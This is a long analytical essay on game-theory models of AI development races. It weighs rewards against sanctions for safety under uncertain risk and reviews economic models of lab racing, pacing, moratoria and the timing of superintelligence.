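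Larger rewards don't always help, either. In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) found a similar cycle among players on a grid who shared a common pot with their neighbors and copied their neighbors' strategies. In one set of simulations, contributions to the pot doubled before the players divided them, and rewarding cost very little. Moderate rewards eliminated defectors and left only rewarders. When the reward rose above 0.775, plain cooperators could survive by collecting rewards from neighboring rewarders, and defectors returned by exploiting the plain cooperators. Defectors died out again only when the reward exceeded about 0.87.

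On the grid, rewarders survived among free-riders by forming clusters in which they mostly rewarded each other. They couldn't have done this in a population where anyone may meet anyone, which is what the race model assumes. Developers who compete and share mainly within a small circle might keep rewarding for longer.

### Rewards and sanctions in each zone

Han and colleagues simulated both incentives over a range of values for s_α and s_β. In the compliance zone, neither rewards nor sanctions disturb the safe outcome. With rewards, though, almost all developers in this zone are ordinary safe developers, and hardly any are rewarders.

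In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do over most of the range. Rewards do better only when the giver gives up a lot (large s_α) and the recipient gains much more (much larger s_β). For example, with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the population was unsafe less often under rewards than under sanctions, both at β = 0.01 and at β = 0.1.

Rewards outperform sanctions only when giving them slows the rewarder a lot. Han and colleagues attribute this to free-riding, which becomes more tempting as the reward grows and so moves the population faster from rewarding to ordinary safe conduct. The weakness of sanctions that slow the sanctioner just as much probably matters more. The main advantage of sanctions is that they can let a safe developer beat an unsafe one to the prize, which no reward does, but a sanctioner who gives up a speed of 1 or more can't win. With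 s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, sanctioners must make up about 28% of the population before they earn more than unsafe developers, compared with 18% for rewarders.

By the model's measure, the ranking reverses in the innovation zone. Cheap and strong sanctions suppress unsafe development, while rewards left it almost universal at every combination that Han and colleagues tried. They base their advice for cases of unknown risk on this contrast. It also held when they raised β to 0.1, and when they gave unsafe developers some chance of being caught and losing a round's income.

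These comparisons measure how often developers are unsafe, not how much they earn. In simpler games, the choice of measure affects which incentive looks better. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma among 50 players who could punish defectors or reward cooperators at a cost of 1. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced a higher total payoff in most cases. Punishing lowers both players' payoffs, whereas rewarding lowers the giver's but raises the recipient's. As the incentive's effect grew relative to its cost, total payoffs generally rose with rewards and usually fell with punishments.

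The same difference exists in the race in principle, since two rewarders earn 126 each and two sanctioners earn only 51. But developers earn 126 only while rewarders are common, which they almost never are. Once free-riders have replaced the rewarders, everyone earns 51, as in a population of sanctioners. Rewarders would have to stay common for longer than they do in this model for their advantage in total payoff to matter much.

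### When developers can do either

Han and colleagues also ran simulations with ordinary safe developers, unsafe developers, sanctioners and rewarders. Like ordinary safe developers, sanctioners stay safe and accept help from rewarders but give none. Sanctioners therefore displace rewarders as easily as other free-riders do, and rewarders cannot displace them.

Unsafe conduct was then about as common in all three zones as it was with sanctions alone. This includes the innovation zone, so the presence of rewarders doesn't prevent over-regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are more likely to prevail if developers are left to organize incentives among themselves. Developers who are free to help each other may not do so, even where helping would do less harm.

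Local interaction might change this as well. Nguyen and colleagues placed plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders on a grid of 10,000 players, each of whom played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbors. All four strategies could survive together when players gave up little of their own payoff to change another player's by a large amount. Punishers increased cooperation more, while rewarders increased total payoffs more. Weak incentives of either kind achieved little. When players had to give up 0.6 units of payoff to change another player's by 1 unit, cooperation eventually died out.

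### Why rewards do little harm at low risk

Rewards leave the innovation zone unchanged partly because they are too weak. Rewarders can be risk-dominant in some part of that zone only if s_β exceeds s_α by more than 2, whatever the speed advantage, and Han and colleagues' generous example does not meet this condition. Even a reward of that size would have little lasting effect, because free-riders would replace the rewarders and unsafe developers would then replace the free-riders. At a disaster probability of 0.1, a lone unsafe developer among ordinary safe ones earns 137, compared with their 51.

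Free-riding therefore limits both the harm that rewards can do at low risk and their benefit at higher risk. Sanctions too weak to let safe developers win also do no harm in the innovation zone.

Leaving unsafe development alone may also no longer be the best outcome once good rewards exist. The definition of the innovation zone compares unsafe developers with ordinary safe ones, who move at a speed of 1. Two rewarders run no risk of disaster, and whenever s_β − s_α > s − 1 they also move faster than two unsafe developers, so they earn more at every disaster probability, including zero. At a disaster probability of 0.1, with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, two rewarders would earn 126 each, while two unsafe developers would earn 69 each.

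Unsafe conduct spreads anyway, because an unsafe developer facing a rewarder earns 137. By the model's measure, rewards of this strength would therefore turn the innovation zone into another dilemma, in which developers stay unsafe although they could all be safer and faster. If a government paid for the rewards, they would not depend on rewarders surviving among free-riders, so they might achieve more, but they might also do more harm.

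## The argument for rewards when the risk is unknown

Written out in steps, Han and colleagues' argument for preferring rewards while the risk is unknown is:

1. The right policy depends on the zone. Developers need a push towards safety in the dilemma zone, but in the innovation zone they do better unrestrained.
2. While a technology is new, nobody knows which zone it is in.
3. A sanction used in the innovation zone does harm, because it suppresses risk-taking that was worthwhile.
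4. A reward used in the innovation zone does no harm, because developers carry on as before.
5. Governments should therefore begin with rewards, and turn to sanctions if they find that the risk is high.

They make an exception for technologies that people can recognize early as dangerous, such as new aircraft models, medical products and biotechnology, and suggest strong sanctions for these. They also say that their preference for rewards agrees with historical research on public rewards in British innovation policy and with proposals for Covid-19 vaccines. Both the research and the proposals are about encouraging innovation, which makes them weak evidence about how to encourage precautions.

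The third step holds for only some sanctions. A sanction over-regulates when it lets the safe developer win, which requires s_β − s_α > s − 1. If it takes 1 off the unsafe developer's speed and 0.3 off the sanctioner's, this happens only when the speed advantage is below 1.7. When skipping precautions makes a developer twice as fast, the unsafe developer stays ahead despite the same sanction, so the sanction does not over-regulate. A sanction of fixed strength therefore over-regulates only when the speed advantage is small, which is also where the innovation zone is narrow.

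The fourth step is true in the simulations, but partly because free-riders soon replace the rewarders. A policy with no effect would also pass this test.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The second step comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that a society can easily change a technology in its early stages, but doesn't yet know enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. And "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

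The argument for rewards relies on only the first half of this dilemma. It depends on a government still being able to bring in sanctions once it has learned that the risk is high. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that this may be difficult because, by then, people and firms have a stake in the technology and resist control.

According to the same article, the dilemma is also less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already understand what exhaust does, even when the engine is new. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyze because their worst failures are rare and have complicated causes, but a fairly small number of competent organizations run them and can build in several layers of protection. Technologies have been hardest to control when they cause harm in unfamiliar ways,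 when the harm depends on how people respond to them, or when they are broad, loosely defined capabilities. The case for starting with rewards applies mainly to these hard-to-control technologies, and Han and colleagues' exception for aircraft is consistent with this.

A good safety record doesn't reveal p_r, though, because p_r is the probability of disaster for a developer who skips every precaution. Aviation's record comes from an industry that takes many precautions. Regulators of a well-controlled technology may never find out what p_r was.

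Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and then undo at little cost. He thought it pointless to maximize expected gains when nobody can predict the consequences. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that no one can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. The same objection applies to choosing between rewards and sanctions, because anyone who calls one of them safer is making at least a rough guess about how likely each zone is.

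### From "no harm in one zone" to "safer overall"

A simple calculation based on the race model, though not one Han and colleagues make, illustrates what such a guess involves. Suppose the speed advantage is 1.5 and every disaster probability p_r between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a developer in a safe pair earns 1, a developer in an unsafe pair earns 1.5 × (1 − p_r). The two payoffs are equal when p_r is 1/3.

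Suppose that each policy works like a switch, so that every developer is unsafe when p_r is below some threshold t and safe when it is above. If t is higher than 1/3, the developers lose something whenever p_r falls between 1/3 and t, because they would have earned more by being safe. The expected loss is

∫ from 1/3 to t of [1 − 1.5(1 − p)] dp = 0.75 × (t − 1/3)².

If a sanction forces everyone to be safe at every level of risk, the loss falls in the innovation zone instead:

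∫ from 0 to 1/3 of [1.5(1 − p) − 1] dp = 0.75 × (1/3)² = 0.083.

Putting in the thresholds for the incentives already described gives:

| Policy | Developers are safe above | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No effective incentive | 0.778 | 0.75 × 0.444² = 0.148 |
| Reward with s_α = s_β | 0.778 | 0.75 × 0.444² = 0.148 |
| Sanction that forces safety everywhere | 0 | 0.75 × 0.333² = 0.083 |
| Sanction with s_α = s_β = 1 | 0.602 | 0.75 × 0.268² = 0.054 |
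| Reward with s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 | 0.444 | 0.75 × 0.111² = 0.009 |

The argument for rewards is an argument against sanctions that force safety everywhere, yet such a sanction loses only slightly more than half as much as leaving developers alone. A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient never does harm in the innovation zone, but it is tied for the worst policy in the table. Doing no harm in one zone doesn't make a policy safer overall, because the policy may also do no good in the others.

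The generous reward does best, but it has an advantage over the equal-cost sanction because it gives the recipient twice the speed it takes from the giver. A stronger equal-cost sanction would do better than the generous reward. The expected loss is 0.005 when s_α = s_β = 1.4, and zero when both are 1.5 or more, because the threshold then falls exactly at 1/3.

The calculation leaves out the cycles in the simulations, so it understates the expected loss, most of all for the generous reward. Once free-riders have replaced the rewarders, safety can last only when the risk is above about 0.67, not 0.444. Moving the threshold to 2/3 raises the expected loss to 0.75 × (1/3)² = 0.083, the same as the loss from forcing safety everywhere. The actual loss would be higher still, because the population is unsafe some of the time even above 2/3. The equal-cost sanction also cycles, so it too does worse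 than its threshold suggests.

The calculation also omits the gains from faster safe work, which makes rewards look worse. Two developers who keep exchanging the generous reward earn 2.5 each on this scale, more than an unsafe pair earns at any level of risk. If rewarders stayed common, these gains would outweigh every loss in the table. The calculation ignores the cost of running the policies, too, and any harm to people outside the race.

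### What the ranking depends on

A developer loses 0.25 on average in the innovation zone if the government forces safety everywhere, and 0.33 on average in the dilemma zone if the government does nothing. The government should therefore force safety if it thinks the dilemma zone is at least three quarters as likely as the innovation zone. When every disaster probability is equally likely, the dilemma zone is more likely than the innovation zone, which is why forced safety did better than no incentive in the table. If the government were sure that the disaster probability was no higher than 0.5, doing nothing would be better, since a developer would then lose only 0.042, compared with 0.167 under forced safety.

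The speed advantage is just as important, and a government may know no more about it than about the risk. For any s, with all disaster probabilities equally likely, the expected losses are

(s − 1)²/(2s) if everyone has to be safe, and 2/(9s) if there is no effective incentive.

Forcing safety and doing nothing lose the same amount when s, the speed advantage from skipping precautions, is 5/3. If skipping precautions makes developers twice as fast, forcing safety loses 0.25 and doing nothing loses 0.11. But a given sanction can't force safety at every speed advantage. The sanction with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 stops doing so at 1.7, just above the point where forcing safety becomes worse than doing nothing. A government that could ban unsafe development outright could force safety at any speed advantage, and so could do far more damage.

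In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) treat the disaster probability and the speed advantage as unknown, averaging over probabilities from 0 to 1 and speed advantages from 1 to 5, all equally likely. This equal weighting favors the innovation zone, which contains about 60% of the possible races. By the formulas above, forced safety would lose 0.70 on average across these ranges, compared with 0.09 for doing nothing.

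Bova and colleagues compare two ways of catching unsafe developers and slowing them down. A government regulator that always inspects thoroughly removes the dilemma zone but over-regulates heavily outside it. Private regulators, whom the government pays unless they fail to catch unsafe conduct, over-regulate much less, because they don't profit from investing in good inspections where inspections won't deter anyone. In an example about language models, Bova and colleagues suppose that the risk is around 50% and the speed advantage around 4. The innovation zone then extends up to a risk of 75%, so they expect regulation to do mostly harm. They also point out that if risk rises with the speed advantage, many more races fall in the dilemma zone.

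The choice also depends on how efficient each incentive is. To match the threshold of the equal-cost sanction in the table, a reward must give the recipient about 0.8 more speed than it takes from the giver, and free-riders raise that figure. Nobody has measured these quantities for real rewards or sanctions. A government could avoid some of the guesswork by sanctioning only developers who had promised to be safe.

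### Expected value, worst case and regret

Treating every disaster probability as equally likely is itself a choice. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls this the Laplace criterion, which is expected-value reasoning with a uniform distribution. A government could instead assign no probabilities and use one of two rules described in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Under the *maximin* rule, it picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the *minimax-regret* rule, it works out how far each policy could fall short of the best it could have done had it known the truth, and picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall.

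Applied to the same illustration, they give:

| Policy | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No effective incentive, or reward with s_α = s_β | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sanction that forces safety everywhere | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sanction with s_α = s_β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward with s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With no incentive, the worst case occurs when the probability of disaster is just below 0.78, where developers are still unsafe and earn only 0.33 instead of 1. Developers forced to be safe always earn 1, so the regret from forcing safety is greatest when there is no danger and an unsafe pair would have earned 1.5.

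Under maximin, the government should force everyone to be safe. If "safer" means having the least bad worst case, the over-regulating sanction is safer, and Han and colleagues' conclusion is wrong even in their own model. The generous reward is best under both minimax regret and expected value. But if free-riding means that the reward keeps developers safe only above 2/3, its largest regret rises to 0.50 and the equal-cost sanction does better under both rules, at least if we ignore the sanction's own cycles.

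*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls maximin ultra-pessimistic and finds that it typically keeps the status quo whatever the data show, a well-known concern that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In the race, a government following maximin would insist on safety as long as it couldn't rule out a disaster probability above 1/3, even if nearly all the evidence pointed to a low probability.

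Minimax regret takes account of missed opportunities, but it can change its ranking of two policies when a third becomes available. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) discusses this objection and concludes that it isn't a good enough reason to abandon the rule. In the race, for example, suppose a government could keep rewards going permanently, so that safe developers always earned 2.5. Compared with that, forced safety has a regret of 1.5 and the generous peer reward has a regret of up to 1.67, so forced safety now ranks higher. The best achievable payoff no longer varies with the risk, and when that is true, minimax regret and maximin always agree.

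Regret also depends on the range of possibilities considered. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy by testing 100 candidate policies in each of 100 possible states of the world. A similar exercise for technology races would have to vary both the speed advantage and the risk. If s could be as high as 5, forced safety would have a regret of up to 4, while the largest regret from doing nothing is 0.67 for every s.

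If the losses from a disaster could far exceed a developer's winnings, expected value and minimax regret might favor forced safety too, as maximin already does. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) discusses the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before anyone has proven harm and often make developers prove that their work is safe. Critics say that this gives up too many benefits, but the paper argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself favor precaution when a harm would spread quickly through a whole system. The race model includes no such harm, because a disaster takes away only what the developer gained.

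### Learning about harm before acting

Han and colleagues advise rewarding safe developers first and sanctioning unsafe ones later. Economists who have studied how a society should adopt a technology while learning about its dangers sometimes recommend the reverse order, with restraint first and more freedom later.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is better to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others gradually.

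In the main example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one does happen, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology at that point would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage worth between one and five times their output. The probability that a disaster will ever happen falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. Full adoption takes around 40 years.

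If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute this surprising result to two effects. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the large benefits still to come. In the race model, by contrast, a larger speed advantage widens the range of risk levels at which developers should go ahead.

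Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Both policies are closer to sanctions than to rewards, although they apply to using the technology rather than to skipping precautions.

This conclusion depends on the danger becoming known with time alone. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only if people use the technology. In Gans's two-period model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered before the second.

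Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If using it reveals nothing about the risk, a society should adopt it when the probability of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because they can avoid a second period of damage. If they can't stop, full adoption is worthwhile only below about 15%. Even then, a society slightly too pessimistic to adopt the technology without the chance to learn may want to use it a little to find out whether it is harmful.

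Gans's result suggests a better argument for rewards than the one Han and colleagues give. If people can learn the probability of disaster only by watching unsafe developers, a sanction that eliminates unsafe development also eliminates the evidence, whereas weak rewards leave many unsafe developers to observe. The argument works only if early disasters are small enough to survive and people can still change course afterwards. It fails if tests or trials can reveal the danger, or if the first disaster comes after somebody has won the prize.

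### Which incentive is easier to undo

A government that expects to learn more about the risk should also consider how easily it can reverse each incentive. It can usually lift a sanction legally as soon as the risk turns out to be low. But lifting the sanction doesn't give the prize to a developer who lost the race in the meantime, and it doesn't restore finished work if the sanction was severe enough to destroy it.

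Rewards are not much easier to take back. A developer who has received knowledge keeps it, and in the race model a single round of generous help is enough for the recipient to beat the rewarder to the prize. Subsidies also create firms that depend on them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), conclude that Collingridge's views imply that governments should keep alternatives open rather than lavish subsidies or tax allowances on favored technologies. This is awkward for an argument that uses his dilemma to recommend rewards. A government could reduce the problem by paying for precautions that any developer can use, such as shared testing methods, rather than backing particular firms or designs.

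Under Collingridge's test, it also matters how quickly people would notice a mistake. If a sanction makes everyone safe when the risk is low, the lost progress is hard to see. If a reward fails to make developers safe when the risk is high, people may find out only through a disaster. The mistaken sanction is easier to correct but harder to notice. Good testing would help with both mistakes, but it strengthens the case for sanctions more, because a government could then restrain developers early and have some way of knowing when to stop.

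## Safer for whom: developers' gains and everyone's risk

Calling one policy safer than another can mean that it is less likely to reduce developers' total payoff, or that it is less likely to end in disaster. Han and colleagues use the first meaning, because they judge every outcome by developers' average payoff.

The simulations of the innovation zone use a disaster probability of 25%. Rewards leave nearly every developer there unsafe, so about a quarter of developers lose everything they gained. A strong sanction that takes little from whoever imposes it can keep most of them safe. The sanction still does worse by the model's measure, because safe developers earn 51 per round while unsafe ones average about 58, even with the disasters included. Safe developers continue to earn less than unsafe ones up to a disaster probability of 33%, where the innovation zone ends.

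Anyone who mainly wants fewer disasters would usually prefer sanctions to rewards instead. Sanctions can reduce unsafe conduct in the innovation zone, where rewards have no effect, and they usually do at least as well as rewards in the dilemma zone.

The developers' payoff is a reasonable measure if nobody else gets hurt. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by contrasting the AI race with climate change, where missing a shared target harms every party. They argue that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users. But users are not players in the model, so the payoffs exclude their losses. If a drug company cut its trials short and its product injured patients, the payoffs would include only the company's lost winnings.

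### Adding losses outside the race

A small change to the payoffs brings the other losses in. It is only an illustration, since the race models give no estimate of how large these losses are. As before, let a developer in a safe pair earn 1 and a developer in an unsafe pair earn s × (1 − p_r) on average. Suppose that each disaster also does harm worth E to other people, in the same units. This harm is the external loss. Unsafe development is then better overall only if

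s × (1 − p_r) − p_r × E > 1,

which puts the top of the innovation zone at

p_r = (s − 1)/(s + E).

When E is zero, this equals the old boundary, 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, an external loss of 10 lowers the boundary from 33% to 4.3%. Developers don't bear this loss, so they behave as before, and unsafe conduct still spreads by imitation up to a disaster probability of 78%. Nearly all of the innovation zone therefore becomes part of the dilemma zone.

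An external loss of 10 is not extreme. It corresponds to harm of about 6.7 times a developer's half of the prize, because the model counts winnings per round and an unsafe race has fewer rounds. If the prize were worth $3 billion, each disaster would cause about $10 billion in harm.

The expected losses from each policy change too. With every disaster probability equally likely, forcing everyone to be safe loses (s − 1)²/(2(s + E)). If developers are unsafe up to a threshold t above the new boundary, the loss is (s + E)/2 times the square of the distance between t and the boundary. At s = 1.5 this gives:

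| External loss E | Innovation zone ends at | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from forcing safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.417 | 0.050 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 3.10 | 0.011 | 285 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 30.3 | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

The generous reward, which did best in most of the earlier comparisons, now loses 0.92 when E is 10, even if free-riders don't weaken it. A sanction with equal cost and effect loses at least 0.48, because it can't make developers safe when the disaster probability is below a third. The sanction that the 2021 paper warns against, which forces safety everywhere, loses only 0.011.

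Forcing safety overtakes the generous reward at a much smaller external loss than 10. At s = 1.5, it does so once E exceeds 0.75, whether one goes by expected value or by minimax regret. A large speed advantage favors leaving developers alone, but not by enough to survive a moderate external loss. Forcing safety is better than doing nothing whenever

E > s(3s − 5)/(3s − 1),

which is 0.4 at s = 2 and about 3.6 at s = 5. Over the wide range of races that Bova and colleagues considered, an external loss of 10 lowers the average loss from forced safety from 0.70 to 0.19 and raises the loss from doing nothing from 0.09 to about 3.3.

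This calculation counts only against rewards that don't change how unsafe developers behave. If a government could keep generous rewards going permanently, developers would be both safe and fast, and the size of E wouldn't matter.

### When a disaster also hits rivals

Han and colleagues did consider wider harm in the supplement to their earlier paper, using a variant in which a safe rival also loses a fraction γ of its payoff when an unsafe developer has a disaster. At γ = 0 the risk is personal, as in the main model, and at γ = 1 the safe rival loses its whole payoff too. They found that this shared harm made no difference to the zones when the prize is near, and they describe their results as robust to collective risk.

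The zones stay the same because the variant adds very little harm. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns almost nothing, so a disaster can reduce its earnings only slightly. The boundary of the innovation zone cannot move at all, because it depends on a comparison between a population of safe developers and a population of unsafe ones, and the added loss occurs only when a safe developer meets an unsafe one. The variant adds no harm between two unsafe rivals and still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

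In a stricter variant, a disaster caused by either of two unsafe developers would ruin both. If their disasters are independent, each keeps its winnings with probability (1 − p_r)², and the pair does better by being unsafe only when the disaster probability is below 1 − 1/√s. At s = 1.5, this threshold is 18%, compared with 33% in the original model. With five unsafe developers, any of whom could ruin all five, the threshold is about 8%. These thresholds include only the developers' own losses.

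When the prize is distant, the fraction γ does affect which strategy spreads, because safe developers now suffer from their rivals' disasters. They look less successful, so fewer developers copy them. With no detection and the usual values, setting γ = 1 raises the disaster probability above which tit-for-tat spreads from 0.25 to 0.5. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement in social welfare, since developers in that range earn more on average if they all take the risk. That average includes no harm to safe developers because none are left.

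### When firms slow down on their own

Several economic models from 2026 assume that a disaster would end every firm's profits, whichever firm caused it. Each firm then has a selfish reason to be cautious, and firms sometimes hold back without any sanction or reward.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms with no finish line. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed between 0 and 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and the danger may grow with the gap. A firm's profits rise with its own technology at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β.

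Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing risk does. It determines what two firms that start level with safety research will do:

| Effective hazard | What firms can sustain |
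|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

In one example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of initial profit, and racing forever is worth 0.34. Both firms are better off if both pace, but racing is the best reply for a firm that expects the other to race regardless.

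In this middle range, a firm can deter its rival from speeding up by threatening to race in return. This works, unlike tit-for-tat in the race for a near prize, because profits keep coming in and a brief lead doesn't settle who gets them. But a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so at moderate risks firms can sustain pacing only if they detect each other's progress soon enough.

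Below the lower cutoff, firms race because faster profit growth outweighs their own expected losses, which are the only losses in the model. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms also counted losses to society, pacing would be easier to support and firms would be bound to race over a smaller range of risks. So even when a disaster is shared, what is best for the firms may be too dangerous for everyone else at some levels of risk.

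Firms face a harder problem when they can only stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) show that when the risk is high relative to the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does too. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, one can stop first and count on the other to follow, so development never goes past a definite point. If each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

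When trust is low and firms think their rival is likely the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work, can serve a country's own interests once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of winning the race.

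### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much slower developers would go if they chose a speed together. The model follows three AI laboratories from a system that automates AI engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

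Gan took several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The results describe that scenario, not any actual laboratory:

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
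| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The difference comes from how large a reduction in risk each would require to delay another month. If the laboratories decided jointly, they would wait another month as long as it lowered the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it would need three times as large a reduction, or 0.0075. It would need a further 0.075 to make up for its lower chance of winning the prize. The total, 0.0825, is 33 times what the joint decision requires.

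The common rule maximizes the laboratories' own joint payoff, not the goals of an especially cautious regulator. Much like Han and colleagues' measure, it leaves out consumers and anyone else a catastrophe would harm. Under this rule, the laboratories would still choose to take nearly four times as long.

Much of this contrast with the race model comes from how much an early finish is worth. Gan discounts the future at 3% a year, so a 51-month delay lowers the value of the winnings by only about 12%. Han and colleagues' method would instead require dividing the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the number of months. Racing and the 69-month rule then nearly tie, at 1.39% and 1.36% per month, and the 30-month rule beats both at 1.77%.

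Gan's scenario also suggests that a policy may achieve little if it requires more safety work but doesn't limit speed. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%, because the laboratories respond to the lower danger by spending all their remaining computing power on capabilities. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4.1%. Gan expects the laboratories' response to limit what the audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026 can achieve.

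Restraint by a single laboratory doesn't do much better. If one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace alone, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

The gap between racing and the common rule is smaller when the technology is less dangerous, but still large. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. In the race model with s = 1.5, a disaster probability of 25% falls in the innovation zone.

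Sharing knowledge, which Han and colleagues give as an example of a reward, could also slow the race. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer help a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance a frontier that all of them share, so each would weigh the whole danger of going faster. Gan finds that the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual publication falls well short of this, since laboratories release some findings late, keep others private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

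### What delay costs

Slower development also delays the technology's benefits, and for some technologies those include saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately rather than never would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

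1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

This has the same form as the boundary of the innovation zone, 1 − 1/s, with 35 in place of the speed advantage s. If successful development raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, the same as in a race with s = 1.5. In both cases, the tolerable risk depends on how much better the outcome is if all goes well.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between now and never. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the danger. If the initial risk is low, the best delay is then usually zero. Otherwise it is often a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

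Gan's common rule, with its delay of 51 months, is close to this advice. At the current death rate, about 260 million people would die during those months. But if a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, reducing its chance from 75% to 6% would save about 5.5 billion lives on average. On these numbers, waiting saves more lives even if a superintelligence could have prevented every death in the meantime. It would no longer do so if the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than about 3 percentage points, so the case for waiting depends on how productive safety research is.

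Another 2026 model, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that productivity as unknown. In it, a single laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path at its original speed. Because computing power keeps growing during the wait, the laboratory later needs a smaller share of it for capabilities and can use the rest for safety.

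In the version designed for weak safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, 7.5 months of preparation are enough to meet the same limits on danger and delay, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%. If it is less than 57% as productive as in that scenario, no policy can keep the monthly danger under Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year.

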